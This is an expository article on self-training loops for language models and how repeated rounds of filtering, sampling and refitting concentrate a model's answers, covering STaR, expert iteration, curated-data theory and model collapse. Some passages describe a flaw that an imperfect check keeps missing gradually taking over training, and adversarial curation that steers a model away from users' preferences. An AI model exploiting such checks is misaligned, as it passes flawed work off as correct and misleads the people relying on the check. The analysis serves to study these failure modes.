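# Self-training on a model's own filtered outputs, and how repeated rounds concentrate its answers

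## The self-training loop and what sharpening means

Self-training teaches a machine-learning model from its own outputs. The model answers a set of questions, a rule selects which answers to keep, and training makes the model more likely to give those answers. The updated model answers questions again, and the cycle repeats. Developers of large language models like the method because a model produces answers cheaply, while expert-written training data is expensive and hard to scale, as Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*. Their definition of self-improvement allows a separate checker or a teacher model to take part, as long as the loop runs without people correcting it.

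After several rounds, a self-trained model often puts most of its probability on a few answers and rarely gives others that it used to give. Some of this narrowing is intended, since a model that has learned to add should settle on one answer to 48 + 27. But narrowing can also happen on questions with many good answers, where it is a loss.

### The loop, run on addition problems

The loop repeats three steps: drawing answers from the current model, filtering them, and fitting the model to the answers that remain. One pass through these steps is a round. The base model is the model before the first round.

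In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran this loop on addition problems. They started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and a pool of 50,000 additions of two numbers with up to five digits. In each round, they took 10,000 problems from the pool, put a few worked examples before each, and had the model write out its working, digit by digit with the carries, and then the total. The filter kept the working only if the total was correct. When the model failed, it tried again with the correct total in the prompt as a hint. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-J to reproduce the kept workings and used the fine-tuned model to generate the next batch of workings.

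At first, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After one round with the hint, it got 32% right, and after 16 rounds its accuracy across sums of all lengths was 89.5%. A version trained on 10,000 sums and their totals, with no working shown, reached 76.3%.

The answer key in this run is an outside check, a filter that uses information the model does not supply. Test suites and proof checkers are also outside checks. Other versions of the loop filter by a self-score, which is based on the model's likelihood for an answer, a majority vote among its answers, or its own judgment of them. The loop can also run with no filter. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had a small model answer 3,000 factual questions and then trained it on every answer, right or wrong.

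The two experiments also differ in which model they train each round. Zelikman and colleagues trained the original GPT-J on the new data each time, whereas Sumit and colleagues continued training the latest model. In both experiments, the latest model generates the training data, so any narrowing in one round can carry over to the next.

### Where the loop comes from

Self-training is much older than language models. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that detects a fixed pattern in noise and learns from its own decisions instead of a teacher's. Scudder showed that the machine does not converge to the best possible detector, but in any practical case it performs almost as well.

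Thirty years later, Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, used the loop to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. One example was "plant", which occurred 7,538 times in a body of text. Yarowsky labelled the 82 occurrences near "life" as living plants and the 106 near "manufacturing" as factories, and trained a classifier on those. The classifier then labelled the rest. Yarowsky added the examples whose labels had a probability above a threshold to the training set and repeated the process. Accuracy in Yarowsky's tests exceeded 96%.

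Machine-made labels of this sort are now called pseudo-labels. In their survey *Self-Training*, Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) explain that each round keeps only some of them because a classifier that labelled all the data at once and trained on the result would perform just as it did before. Researchers usually keep the most confident labels, but the survey's authors warn that a very high threshold puts too much trust in a confidence measure that may be biased.

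*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) gave the loop a stronger source of answers. In its method, expert iteration, a neural network plays the board game Hex against itself, and a slow tree search (the "expert") searches ahead from the resulting positions to find better moves. The network (the "apprentice") learns to predict those moves, then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger. The resulting player, which started with no knowledge of strategy, beat MoHex 1.0, a former Olympiad champion program. Expert iteration was an inspiration for Zelikman and colleagues' 2022 work on self-taught reasoning, which used a fixed answer key in place of the expert.

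From 2024 onward, the same ingredients appeared in reinforcement learning, where training raises a numerical reward directly. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on tasks where a program can check the answer, and described it as a simplified form of earlier bootstrapping methods such as self-taught reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied rule-based rewards to mathematics, coding and logic. The model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, and a rule checked whether it was correct. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), one stage of the DeepSeek-R1 pipeline still uses the older loop. It draws candidate answers, selects the best, and fine-tunes on them together with other data, about 800,000 samples in all.

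### A model as a distribution over answers

Self-training narrows how a model's probability is spread across its possible answers. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats a model as a rule $\pi(y \mid x)$ that gives the probability of every complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$.

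Suppose a model asked for an odd prime below ten produces 7 in 70% of draws, 5 in 20% and 3 in 10%. All three answers are correct. The mode is the most probable answer, here 7. The tail is the set of improbable answers, here 5 and 3. For an essay question, the tail would contain an enormous number of texts.

Entropy, $H = -\sum_y \pi(y)\ln \pi(y)$, measures how spread out the distribution is, in units called nats. The 70/20/10 model has an entropy of 0.80 nats. An even split over the three primes has 1.10, a 98/1/1 split has 0.11, and a model that always outputs 7 has zero.

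KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another: $D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$. If training turns the 70/20/10 model into the 98/1/1 model, the divergence of the new model from the old one is 0.28 nats. The order matters, since the divergence of the old model from the new one is about 0.6 nats. Developers often penalize departures from the base model during training by subtracting a multiple of the first divergence from the reward.

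A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often they are right, so that answers given 70% are right 70% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B, the base model that Sumit and colleagues used, was far from calibrated before any self-training. On 600 multiple-choice questions, its average confidence was 96.3% and its accuracy was 57.3%.

Coverage is the probability a model gives to the desired answers. If coverage is 10%, it takes ten samples on average to get one. A related measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A model with a 10% chance on every problem has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of about 65%. A model that always solves 30 problems out of 100 and never solves the other 70 scores 30% on both. The second model has the higher pass@1, but with repeated sampling the first can also solve many problems that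 the second never solves.

Sharpening can now have a definition. Huang, Block and colleagues use the word for any process that tilts a base model toward the answers with the highest self-score. In the limit, the sharpened model returns only the top-scoring answer:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x).$$

The simplest self-score is the base model's own log-likelihood, $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, and sharpening without further qualification will mean a shift toward answers the model already finds likely. The move from 70/20/10 to 98/1/1 is an example. (Optimisation researchers also speak of "progressive sharpening", but they mean that the curvature of the loss grows during training, as in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), which is a different thing.)

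Self-training is useful because a model's likeliest answer can be hard to find without it. Always taking the likeliest next token can miss that answer. Suppose a model starts an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A it splits evenly between two endings, and after B it has only one. Taking the likeliest first token leads to A, where each full answer has a probability of 30%, but the answer beginning with B has a probability of 40%. Huang, Block and colleagues show that finding the likeliest answer is intractable in the worst case, while computing the likelihood of a given answer is easy. Self-training can therefore draw many answers, score them, and train the model to produce the high-scoring ones directly.

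### Matching and maximising

The fit step normally uses log-loss, also called cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\ln \pi(y)$ over the training answers. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, set out the standard identity behind it. If $p$ is the distribution of the training answers, then

$$\text{log-loss} = D(p\,\|\,\pi) + H(p).$$

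The entropy of the data does not depend on the model, so lowering the loss means lowering the divergence, and the loss is lowest when $\pi$ equals $p$. If the training set has 70 sevens, 20 fives and 10 threes, a model that matches these proportions has a loss of 0.80. The 98/1/1 model has a loss of 1.40, and a model that always outputs 7 has an infinite loss because it gives no probability to the fives and threes. With the data in this position in the formula, the divergence is usually called "mode-covering", a term *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also uses, because leaving out any answer in the data greatly increases the loss.

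Reward maximisation, by contrast, does not favour a spread of answers. Its objective is the average score, $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$. Suppose a scorer gives 1.0 to the answer 7, 0.9 to 5 and 0.8 to 3. The 70/20/10 model then scores 0.96 and a model that always says 7 scores 1.0, so the objective favours dropping the other two answers. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that maximising reward alone unavoidably drives a language model to a degenerate distribution. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives the same account of current language-model training, where the effect shows up as repetitive answers. Korbak and Perez show that with a KL penalty, the best model is again a spread-out one. It is the base model updated on the reward, with the base model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. Reinforcement learning with this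 penalty is therefore a form of matching, with that updated model as the target.

How concentrated a model becomes depends on its training targets as well as its loss function. Anthony and colleagues trained two Hex networks with log-loss on 100,000 positions from the same tree search. One network's target in each position was the single move the search had chosen. The other's target was the share of search effort that went to each move, so two moves of similar strength both got weight. The networks were about equally good at predicting the chosen move (47.0% and 47.7% error), but the second was the stronger player by about 50 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players.

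In a self-training loop the filter, too, has a hand in the target. Zelikman and colleagues note that their loop approximates reinforcement learning, and the reason takes one line. Let $r(y)$ be 1 for answers that pass the filter and 0 for the rest. Then

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y) \;=\; \nabla \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y).$$

The left side is, up to a scale factor, the direction in which log-loss training on the kept answers first moves the model. The right side is the direction that increases the share of passing answers fastest. The first small step of log-loss training is therefore also a step of reward maximisation, with the filter as the reward. Their actual procedure only approximates this, because they used the model's most likely workings instead of random samples and took many steps on the same batch.

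This explains why probability moves from answers that fail to answers that pass, but not why a model should narrow among the answers that pass, or narrow when everything passes. If $r(y)$ is 1 for every answer, the right side is the gradient of a sum that always equals one, so it is zero. On average, then, training a model on exact samples from its own distribution should not change it. Yet when Sumit and colleagues ran their loop without a filter, the model's entropy per token on its own answers fell by 60% in four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats. Its accuracy on the separate multiple-choice test hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7% after five rounds.

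Log-loss rewards matching a spread of answers, yet the self-training loop, whose training steps all use log-loss, ends up about where a maximiser would. Part of the explanation must be that the target changes. Huang, Yan and colleagues separate methods with a fixed target from methods whose target depends on the current model, as it does in self-training. Pretraining on a fixed body of text keeps showing the model rare answers, but in self-training the target is the previous model's filtered samples, so an answer that drops out in one round may be absent from the next round's data. The rest of the explanation must be that a real fit, on a finite sample and often with several passes over it, departs from exact matching.

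The answer bears on how hard a trained system optimises, meaning how strongly it favours whatever scores best over what is typical of its training data. Strong optimisation against an imperfect scorer tends to find the scorer's mistakes, which is why DeepSeek-R1's developers avoided learned scorers for reasoning tasks. If enough rounds of log-loss training can produce the same concentration, a system that learned only by imitation may still optimise strongly, depending on what it imitated and for how many rounds.

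## What one round of filtering does to the probabilities

Suppose a model answers one question many times, and the filter keeps each answer $y$ with probability $a(y)$. Of $N$ draws, about $N\,p(y)$ give the answer $y$, and about $N\,p(y)\,a(y)$ of those pass. The total number that pass is about $N\bar a$, where $\bar a=\sum_y p(y)\,a(y)$ is the average chance of passing. With unlimited samples, a model that fits the kept answers perfectly ends the round with

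$$p_{\text{new}}(y)=p(y)\,\frac{a(y)}{\bar a}.$$

An answer gains probability if it passes more often than average and loses probability if it passes less often. Each round multiplies the ratio of any two answers' probabilities by the ratio of their pass rates, because the average pass rate $\bar a$ cancels. Since a pass rate cannot exceed 1, one round can multiply an answer's probability by at most $1/\bar a$. For example, a filter that keeps half the draws can at most double an answer's probability.

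### A perfect check acts once

A perfect yes/no check passes exactly the correct answers. Suppose a model asked for an odd prime below ten answers 9 in 50% of draws, 7 in 35%, 5 in 10% and 3 in 5%. The check removes the nines, so the acceptance rate $\bar a$ is 0.5 and each prime's probability doubles. The model now gives 7 in 70% of draws, 5 in 20% and 3 in 10%, so 7 is still 3.5 times as likely as 5. In a second round every answer passes, $\bar a$ is 1, and the probabilities stay the same.

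The entropy falls from 1.09 to 0.80 nats in this example, entirely because a wrong answer is removed. The KL divergence of the new model from the old one is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. In general it is $-\ln c$, where $c$ is the base model's coverage of the correct answers, so a perfect check changes a model most on the questions it seldom gets right. Later rounds can still help in practice, as they did for Zelikman and colleagues' addition model. Real training completes only part of each step, and training on one question can improve the answers to another, an effect the rule omits because it treats every question separately.

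The ratios among correct answers stay fixed only if training continues until the model matches the kept answers. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question and then takes a small gradient step. In the paper's mathematical model, each way of solving a problem has its own adjustable weight. A step raises the weight of a correct solution in proportion to how often the model already produces it, so common solutions become more likely relative to rare ones. The most common correct solution eventually takes all the probability, even when the check is perfect. Log-loss training to completion on a fixed batch would restore the original ratios, but a loop that draws new answers after every small step never trains to completion on any batch.

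### A noisy check compounds

Most checks make mistakes. Unit tests, for example, cover only some of the inputs a program may receive. Suppose correct answers pass 90% of the time and wrong ones 30%. The odds of a correct answer then triple in each round. If 20% of a model's answers are correct at the start, the odds are 1 to 4, and they rise to 3 to 4, 9 to 4 and 27 to 4 over three rounds. The share of correct answers rises to 43%, 69% and 87%.

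*Odds Law* (2026) proves that passing a single check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the pass rate of correct answers divided by the pass rate of incorrect ones. The proof assumes that the check's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. In a self-training loop, the gain compounds because the improved model generates the next round's answers.

The model improves in the first round even though most of its training data is wrong. Of 100 draws, 18 correct answers and 24 wrong ones pass, so 57% of the kept answers are wrong, but 80% of the model's answers were wrong before. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for the wrong share when a check passes every correct answer and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the wrong ones:

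$$\frac{(1-c)\,\varepsilon}{c+(1-c)\,\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.3, a model that is right 20% of the time gets a training set in which 55% of the answers are wrong. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the figure is 7%.

Whether the loop helps or harms depends on whether correct or wrong answers pass the filter more often. Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, with GRPO on Python programming tasks and adding artificial errors to the test results. Accuracy on separate validation problems rose when correct programs passed more often than wrong ones, and fell when they passed less often. They conclude that noise slows learning but doesn't change the final outcome, as long as correct answers pass more often.

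That conclusion relies on all wrong answers having the same pass rate. Suppose instead that a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time and that 1% of its answers share a particular flaw which the check nearly always misses, so that they pass 95% of the time. The other 39% are ordinary wrong answers with a pass rate of 30%. On average wrong answers pass 32% of the time, so the check looks good. But the flawed answer gains on the correct one by a factor of $0.95/0.90$ in every round, and it draws level after

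$$\frac{\ln(60/1)}{\ln(0.95/0.90)}\approx 76 \text{ rounds.}$$

Accuracy in this example peaks at 97.7% in round 6, when the ordinary mistakes are almost gone. It falls to 96.2% by round 16, and by round 161 the flawed answer has 99% of the probability. Someone who stopped after ten rounds would see high accuracy and have little reason to suspect the check.

*NOVA* (2026), which analyses the limits of discovering knowledge with AI, describes the same feedback. False positives that enter the kept set change what the model generates next, so the errors recur and grow. People can also exploit this process. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that, under specific conditions, a loop with some malicious selections still converges to what genuine users prefer, but it also presents attacks that steer the model away from those preferences.

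### A graded preference multiplies exponentially

If the pass rates stay the same from round to round, $t$ rounds multiply each answer's probability by $a(y)^t$, before rescaling. Writing $r(y)=\ln a(y)$ gives

$$p_t(y)\;\propto\;p_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}.$$

This covers the noisy check if the score is the logarithm of the pass rate, and ratings if the chance of keeping an answer is proportional to $e^{r}$. In the 70/20/10 example, a scorer could give the model's rarest answer the highest score, with 0.8 for 7, 0.9 for 5 and 1.0 for 3.

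| Rounds | 7 | 5 | 3 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 35% | 27% | 37% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 9% | 19% | 71% | 0.78 |
| 40 | 0.2% | 4% | 96% | 0.17 |

The answers spread out before they narrow. After ten rounds the model is close to an even split because the answer 3 has caught up with the others. In later rounds, 3 displaces them. If the scorer and the base model agree on the best answer, as they do when the score is the model's own likelihood, the answers narrow from the start.

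Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the theory of this case with image generators in mind. The image generator Midjourney shows a user four pictures for each request, and the user can choose one to enlarge. A public dataset, JourneyDB, collects the enlarged pictures, and later models may train on them. In the mathematical version, a person sees $K$ candidates drawn from the current model and picks candidate $x_k$ with probability $e^{r(x_k)}/\sum_j e^{r(x_j)}$. Let $w(x)=e^{r(x)}$, and let $W$ be the sum of $w$ over the $K-1$ rivals that $x$ faces. Perfect fitting to the picks multiplies the probability of $x$ by

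$$H(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,w(x)}{w(x)+W}\right],$$

where the average runs over all the sets of rivals that the model might draw.

Suppose a model produces two pictures equally often, and people choose the better one three times out of four when they see one of each. With $K=2$, half of all pairs contain both pictures, so one round raises the better picture's share from 50% to 62.5%. With $K=4$ it reaches 69.4%, and with very large $K$ it approaches 75%. In that limit, the total of $e^{r}$ over the competing samples varies little relative to its average, so the multiplier becomes $e^{r(x)}$ divided by the average of $e^{r}$, which is the exponential rule above.

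The multiplier $H$ never exceeds $K$, since the person keeps one candidate in $K$, so a small $K$ limits how much one round can raise a picture's probability. With four candidates, a picture that the model produces once in a million draws needs at least ten rounds to become common, however much people like it.

### Many rounds act like a weak penalty

Ferbach and colleagues then connect the loop to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If the penalty has weight $\beta$, the best model is the updated base model that Korbak and Perez described, and it is proportional to $p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. It equals the self-trained model after $t$ rounds when

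$$\beta=\frac{1}{t}.$$

One round corresponds to a penalty of 1, ten rounds to 0.1 and a hundred to 0.01. Each round moves moderately away from the latest model, but the latest model changes every round, so nothing keeps the loop close to the base model. As the number of rounds grows, the equivalent penalty goes to zero and the loop approaches maximisation without a penalty.

For finite $K$, Ferbach and colleagues prove that

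$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{t}[e^{r}]+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest score that the base model can reach. As long as the scores of the model's answers vary, the average of $e^r$ must rise. It cannot rise past its maximum, so the variance has to vanish. If the base model gives the top-scoring answers some probability, the loop converges to the base model restricted to those answers, with their original ratios intact. Answers with equal top scores all survive, as the correct answers do under a perfect check. When one answer has the highest score by any margin, it ends up with all the probability.

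### Reference data sets a floor

The picture changes when each training set also contains a fixed share $s$ of reference data, such as real images or samples from the base model:

$$p_{t+1}(x)=s\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)+(1-s)\,p_t(x)\,H(x).$$

An answer's probability can then never fall below $s$ times its reference value. It also has an upper limit if $s$ is larger than $(K-1)/K$. With four candidates and 80% reference data, the theorem of Ferbach and colleagues implies that no answer rises above four times its reference probability. The average of $e^r$ still ends up higher than in the reference data, so the loop improves the model's scores without collapsing.

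Researchers tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and ships. In each round, an image model generated 50,000 pictures, a simulated chooser kept 2,500, and they retrained the model on those. When the chooser's score was a classifier's probability that the picture showed a plane, the output collapsed to planes within ten rounds.

Their other score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class was most likely. This score wasn't designed to favour any class, but the class proportions became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Selecting for apparent quality had unintentionally narrowed the output. Three repeat runs gave similar curves. When two thirds of the training data were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average score rose before levelling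 off.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, ran a similar experiment with a preference for planes and the large-$K$ rule. They mixed in reference data with equal numbers from all ten classes. With 50% reference data, four of the disfavoured classes each still made up 5.9% to 7.7% of the output after 20 rounds, slightly above the 5% floor. With 80%, they each made up 9.7% to 11.3%, against a floor of 8%. Neither run meets the condition for the ceiling, since no share of reference data below 100% satisfies it in the large-$K$ limit, but the floor was enough to keep these classes in the output.

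### Curators who disagree

Real users do not share one score. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, add a random deviation $\varepsilon$ to the score of each candidate, to stand for differences between people and for one person's changing mood. In the large-$K$ limit, the loop depends on these deviations only through

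$$Q(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,r(x)+\varepsilon(x)}\big].$$

Without reference data, the result is the same as before with $Q$ in place of $e^r$, so disagreement does not preserve variety. It does affect which answer wins, because $Q$ averages the exponentials of the scores. If everyone scores an answer 1, its $Q$ is 2.7. If half of the people score another answer 2 and the rest score it 0, its average score is also 1 but its $Q$ is 4.2, so the divisive answer wins.

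Zhao and colleagues also show that if some answers score just below the best, a tiny change in the scores can produce an end point that has no answers in common with the original one. This matters only after many rounds, since a score lead of 0.01 takes 100 rounds to multiply the ratio of two answers' probabilities by $e$. When the reference share is above $(K-1)/K$, they prove that the loop converges to the same end point from any start, and that small changes in the scores move it only slightly. For finite $K$ and smaller shares, they leave open whether the loop converges.

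*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) describes two curators who act in turn. The model's owner selects outputs for training, and the public then selects among the new model's outputs. If the two share some favourites, only those survive. If they share none, then by the paper's theorem the owner's favourites survive and the public only chooses among them. The owner seems to have this advantage because, in this set-up, the model trains directly on the owner's picks, while the public's picks only join a growing pool of data. If both selections fed fully into the next model, the multipliers would combine, and with large $K$ the answer with the highest total score would win regardless of who chose first.

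### How far imitation becomes maximisation

A loop of pure imitation can therefore maximize a score that never appears in its loss function. The same result appeared earlier in reinforcement learning. In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) studied an algorithm that samples behaviour from the current policy, weights it by the reward it earned, and fits a new policy by maximum likelihood. They proved that repeating these steps leads to the best possible policy when the policy can take any form.

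The loop maximises the chance that an answer passes the filter. With a perfect yes/no check, any mixture of correct answers achieves the maximum, so the model need not become repetitive. If the check wrongly accepts a flawed answer, that answer achieves the maximum. How much the answers narrow depends on how finely the filter distinguishes among those that remain.

The theorems also assume that the score stays fixed. Wei and colleagues drop this assumption and let people's preferences drift toward what the model already produces. Without reference data, any answer can then win in the end if it has a large enough head start in both the model's output and people's preferences. In their CIFAR-10 runs, planes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds when the initial preference was for planes, and cats won when it was for cats. A fixed preference would have produced the same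 winners, so the runs show lock-in but not that drifting preferences caused it. If preferences do drift, the loop still concentrates its output, but the result may not be what people most wanted at the start.

Perfect fitting is also a strong assumption. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if a model cannot represent the base model's distribution restricted to valid answers, training with a very small KL penalty tends toward mode collapse instead. Finite sampling causes a separate loss, because an answer that is never sampled cannot enter the training set.

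Even under ideal conditions, multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. Rad and colleagues point out that if a model never produces a correct solution to a problem, training has nothing to amplify. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but a loop that draws a few thousand samples will almost certainly miss an answer with a probability of one in a billion.

Practical loops are also short, which keeps them away from the limit described by the theorems. Five rounds correspond to a KL penalty of 0.2, which changes the probability ratio of two answers whose scores differ by 0.1 by a factor of only 1.6. But the effect also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling the number of rounds. In the plane experiment of Ferbach and colleagues, the scores of planes and other pictures differed by about 5. With that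 difference, a single ideal round with large $K$ would raise planes from 10% to 94% of the output.

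## How rare answers disappear when samples are drawn

Training on a limited number of its own samples is enough to make a model lose rare answers, even without a filter. If the model perfectly fit an unlimited number of its own unfiltered samples, it would not change.

Suppose a model answers one question $n$ times and training then fits the results exactly, so that an answer which came up in 3 of 100 draws gets a probability of 3%. The chance that an answer with probability $p$ never comes up is

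$$(1-p)^n.$$

An answer with probability $p=1\%$ has a 37% chance of never appearing in $n=100$ draws. With 1,000 draws, that answer almost always appears, but an answer with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of being missed. An answer that never appears gets a probability of zero, so no later round can draw it.

A single round of sampling can eliminate many rare answers. Suppose 1,000 different answers each have a probability of 0.05% and together make up half of the model's output. A round of 1,000 draws misses about 607 of them. The remaining 393 or so still make up about half of the output, because each now has on average two and a half times its old probability. Measuring only the total share of unusual answers would therefore not reveal the loss.

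### Luck picks the survivor

A convenient measure of diversity here is the chance that two draws give different answers, $D=1-\sum_y p(y)^2$. For the model that answers 7, 5 and 3 in 70%, 20% and 10% of draws, it is 46%. After a round of exact fitting, drawing twice from the new model amounts to picking twice from the list of $n$ training answers. With chance $1/n$ both picks land on the same entry, so they cannot differ. Otherwise they land on two separate draws from the old model, which differ with chance $D$. On average, then,

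$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{new}}]=\left(1-\frac1n\right)D.$$

With ten samples per round, the average diversity falls from 46% to 16% over ten rounds. With 100 samples it falls only to 42%, and with 1,000 it barely changes. The average diversity halves in about $0.69\,n$ rounds, where $n$ is the number of samples per round.

Each answer's average probability stays the same, since an answer with a 10% chance makes up 10% of the draws on average. In the end one answer has all the probability, so each answer's chance of being the one left equals its starting share. The loop therefore ends on 7 in 70% of runs, on 5 in 20% and on 3 in 10%. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves this for discrete distributions, provided that each model fits its data exactly.

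This kind of drift does not change average accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on every question in a test, and the loop runs on each question separately until only one answer remains. The model ends up always right on about 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Its pass@1 is still about 60%, but its pass@10 has fallen from almost 100% to about 60%.

Loops that update the model after every answer drift too. If a step moves the model a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way toward one sampled answer, the average diversity falls by a fraction $\varepsilon^2$. A hundred steps remove 63% of it when $\varepsilon$ is 10% and 1% when $\varepsilon$ is 1%. Because the loss grows with the square of the step size, larger steps lose more diversity even for the same total movement. Herel and Mikolov (2024), in *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, had GPT-2, a small language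 model from 2019, repeatedly generate a passage and train on it. Collapse came sooner at higher learning rates, and in one run the text had become pure repetition after 133 updates. They also drew the passages with settings that favour likely words, so drift was not the only cause.

### Drift and selection together

A filter pushes the model in the same direction in every run, while drift moves it in a random direction. Larger samples weaken drift and make the filter's effect more reliable. Population geneticists use the same mathematics for genes in a small population and have a standard approximation for how the two forces combine.

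Suppose two answers start with equal probability and one passes the filter 5% more often than the other. The favoured answer replaces the other in about 62% of runs if each round keeps ten answers, and in about 99% if each round keeps 100.

Drift can remove a good but rare answer before the filter makes it more common. It can also remove a flaw. In the earlier example of a noisy check, 1% of the model's answers shared a flaw that the check nearly always missed. If the first round kept 100 answers, there would be a 24% chance that none of them had the flaw, and then the flaw would never take over.

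### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

Numbers drawn from a bell curve behave in much the same way. Draw $n$ numbers from a Gaussian, fit a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, and repeat. The fitted mean sits closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does, so the fitted variance comes out slightly too small. On average it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2_{\text{new}}]=\left(1-\frac1n\right)\sigma^2,$$

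which is the same factor as for diversity. The mean also wanders, by a random amount whose variance is $\sigma^2/n$ in each round. Added up over all rounds, those movements have a total variance equal to that of the original Gaussian. The loop therefore ends with a spike whose position is as uncertain as a single draw from the starting distribution, just as the surviving answer was.

The theorem of Shumailov and colleagues uses the corrected variance estimate, which divides by $n-1$ and is right on average, yet the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. A simpler process shows how both can be true. If a quantity repeatedly grows by half or shrinks by half with equal chance, its average never changes, but one growth and one shrinkage leave it at 75% of where it began. Nearly all runs shrink, while a few reach enormous values and keep the average constant. Those few runs also explain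 the theorem's other result, that the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

### Drawing that favours likely answers

So far, the samples have been drawn according to the model's own probabilities. Developers often avoid sampling a language model's least likely tokens because many of them are mistakes. This shifts the samples further toward the most likely answers, and drawing more samples doesn't correct the shift.

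The commonest setting is temperature. At temperature $T$ the model raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so values below 1 favour likely tokens. If an answer is a single token, as 7, 5 and 3 are, and each round fits its samples exactly, then $t$ rounds give

$$p_t(y)\;\propto\;p_0(y)^{(1/T)^t}.$$

This is a power distribution, meaning the base distribution with every probability raised to a power and rescaled. The exponent grows geometrically with the number of rounds. At a temperature of 0.8, the 70/20/10 model moves to 77/16/7 after one round, and after five rounds the answer 7 has 98% of the probability. Even at 0.9, it has 97% after ten rounds, and the model's diversity is down to 6%. Drift alone would reduce diversity about as much in ten rounds only if each round's sample were as small as five answers.

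Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, and discards the rest. Suppose a model gives 100 one-token answers equal probability, the threshold is 95%, and each new model exactly reproduces the distribution sampled in the previous round. The first round discards five answers. The other 95 then share all the probability, so the next round discards some of them too. After ten rounds, 64 answers are left. The process stops at 19 answers, because each then has more than 5% of the probability and removing one would leave less than 95%. Under the same assumptions, top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, would discard answers only in the first round, because later models would give the discarded tokens no probability.

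In long texts these cuts apply at every token, and their effects are harder to calculate. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe a general pattern in which low temperatures and small top-p or top-k values remove rare events from the text that becomes the next training set, and skills that depend on the tail degrade early.

### Learners who sample and learners who pick the best

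Cognitive scientists found a similar difference in a model of how languages change. In iterated learning, a learner hears some utterances, infers which language produced them, and speaks to the next learner, who does the same. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed learners who apply Bayes' rule and share a prior, a set of starting probabilities for the possible languages. If learners sample a language in proportion to its probability given what they heard, then after many generations the chance that a learner speaks a given language equals its prior probability, however much data each generation passes on. If learners instead choose the most probable language, the outcome depends on both the prior and the amount of data.

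A small example makes the difference concrete. Speakers of language A use a certain word 70% of the time and speakers of language B use it 30% of the time. Each learner hears two utterances, and the prior gives A 60%. In a chain of learners who sample, A is the language 60% of the time. A learner who picks the best hypothesis chooses B only if the word is missing from both utterances. That happens by chance after 9% of A's speakers, so the chain seldom leaves A. It returns from B 51% of the time. In the long run the chain spends

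$$\frac{0.51}{0.51+0.09}=85\%$$

of its time in A. A prior of 51% would give the same 85%, because any preference for A, however slight, settles the cases where the learner hears the word exactly once.

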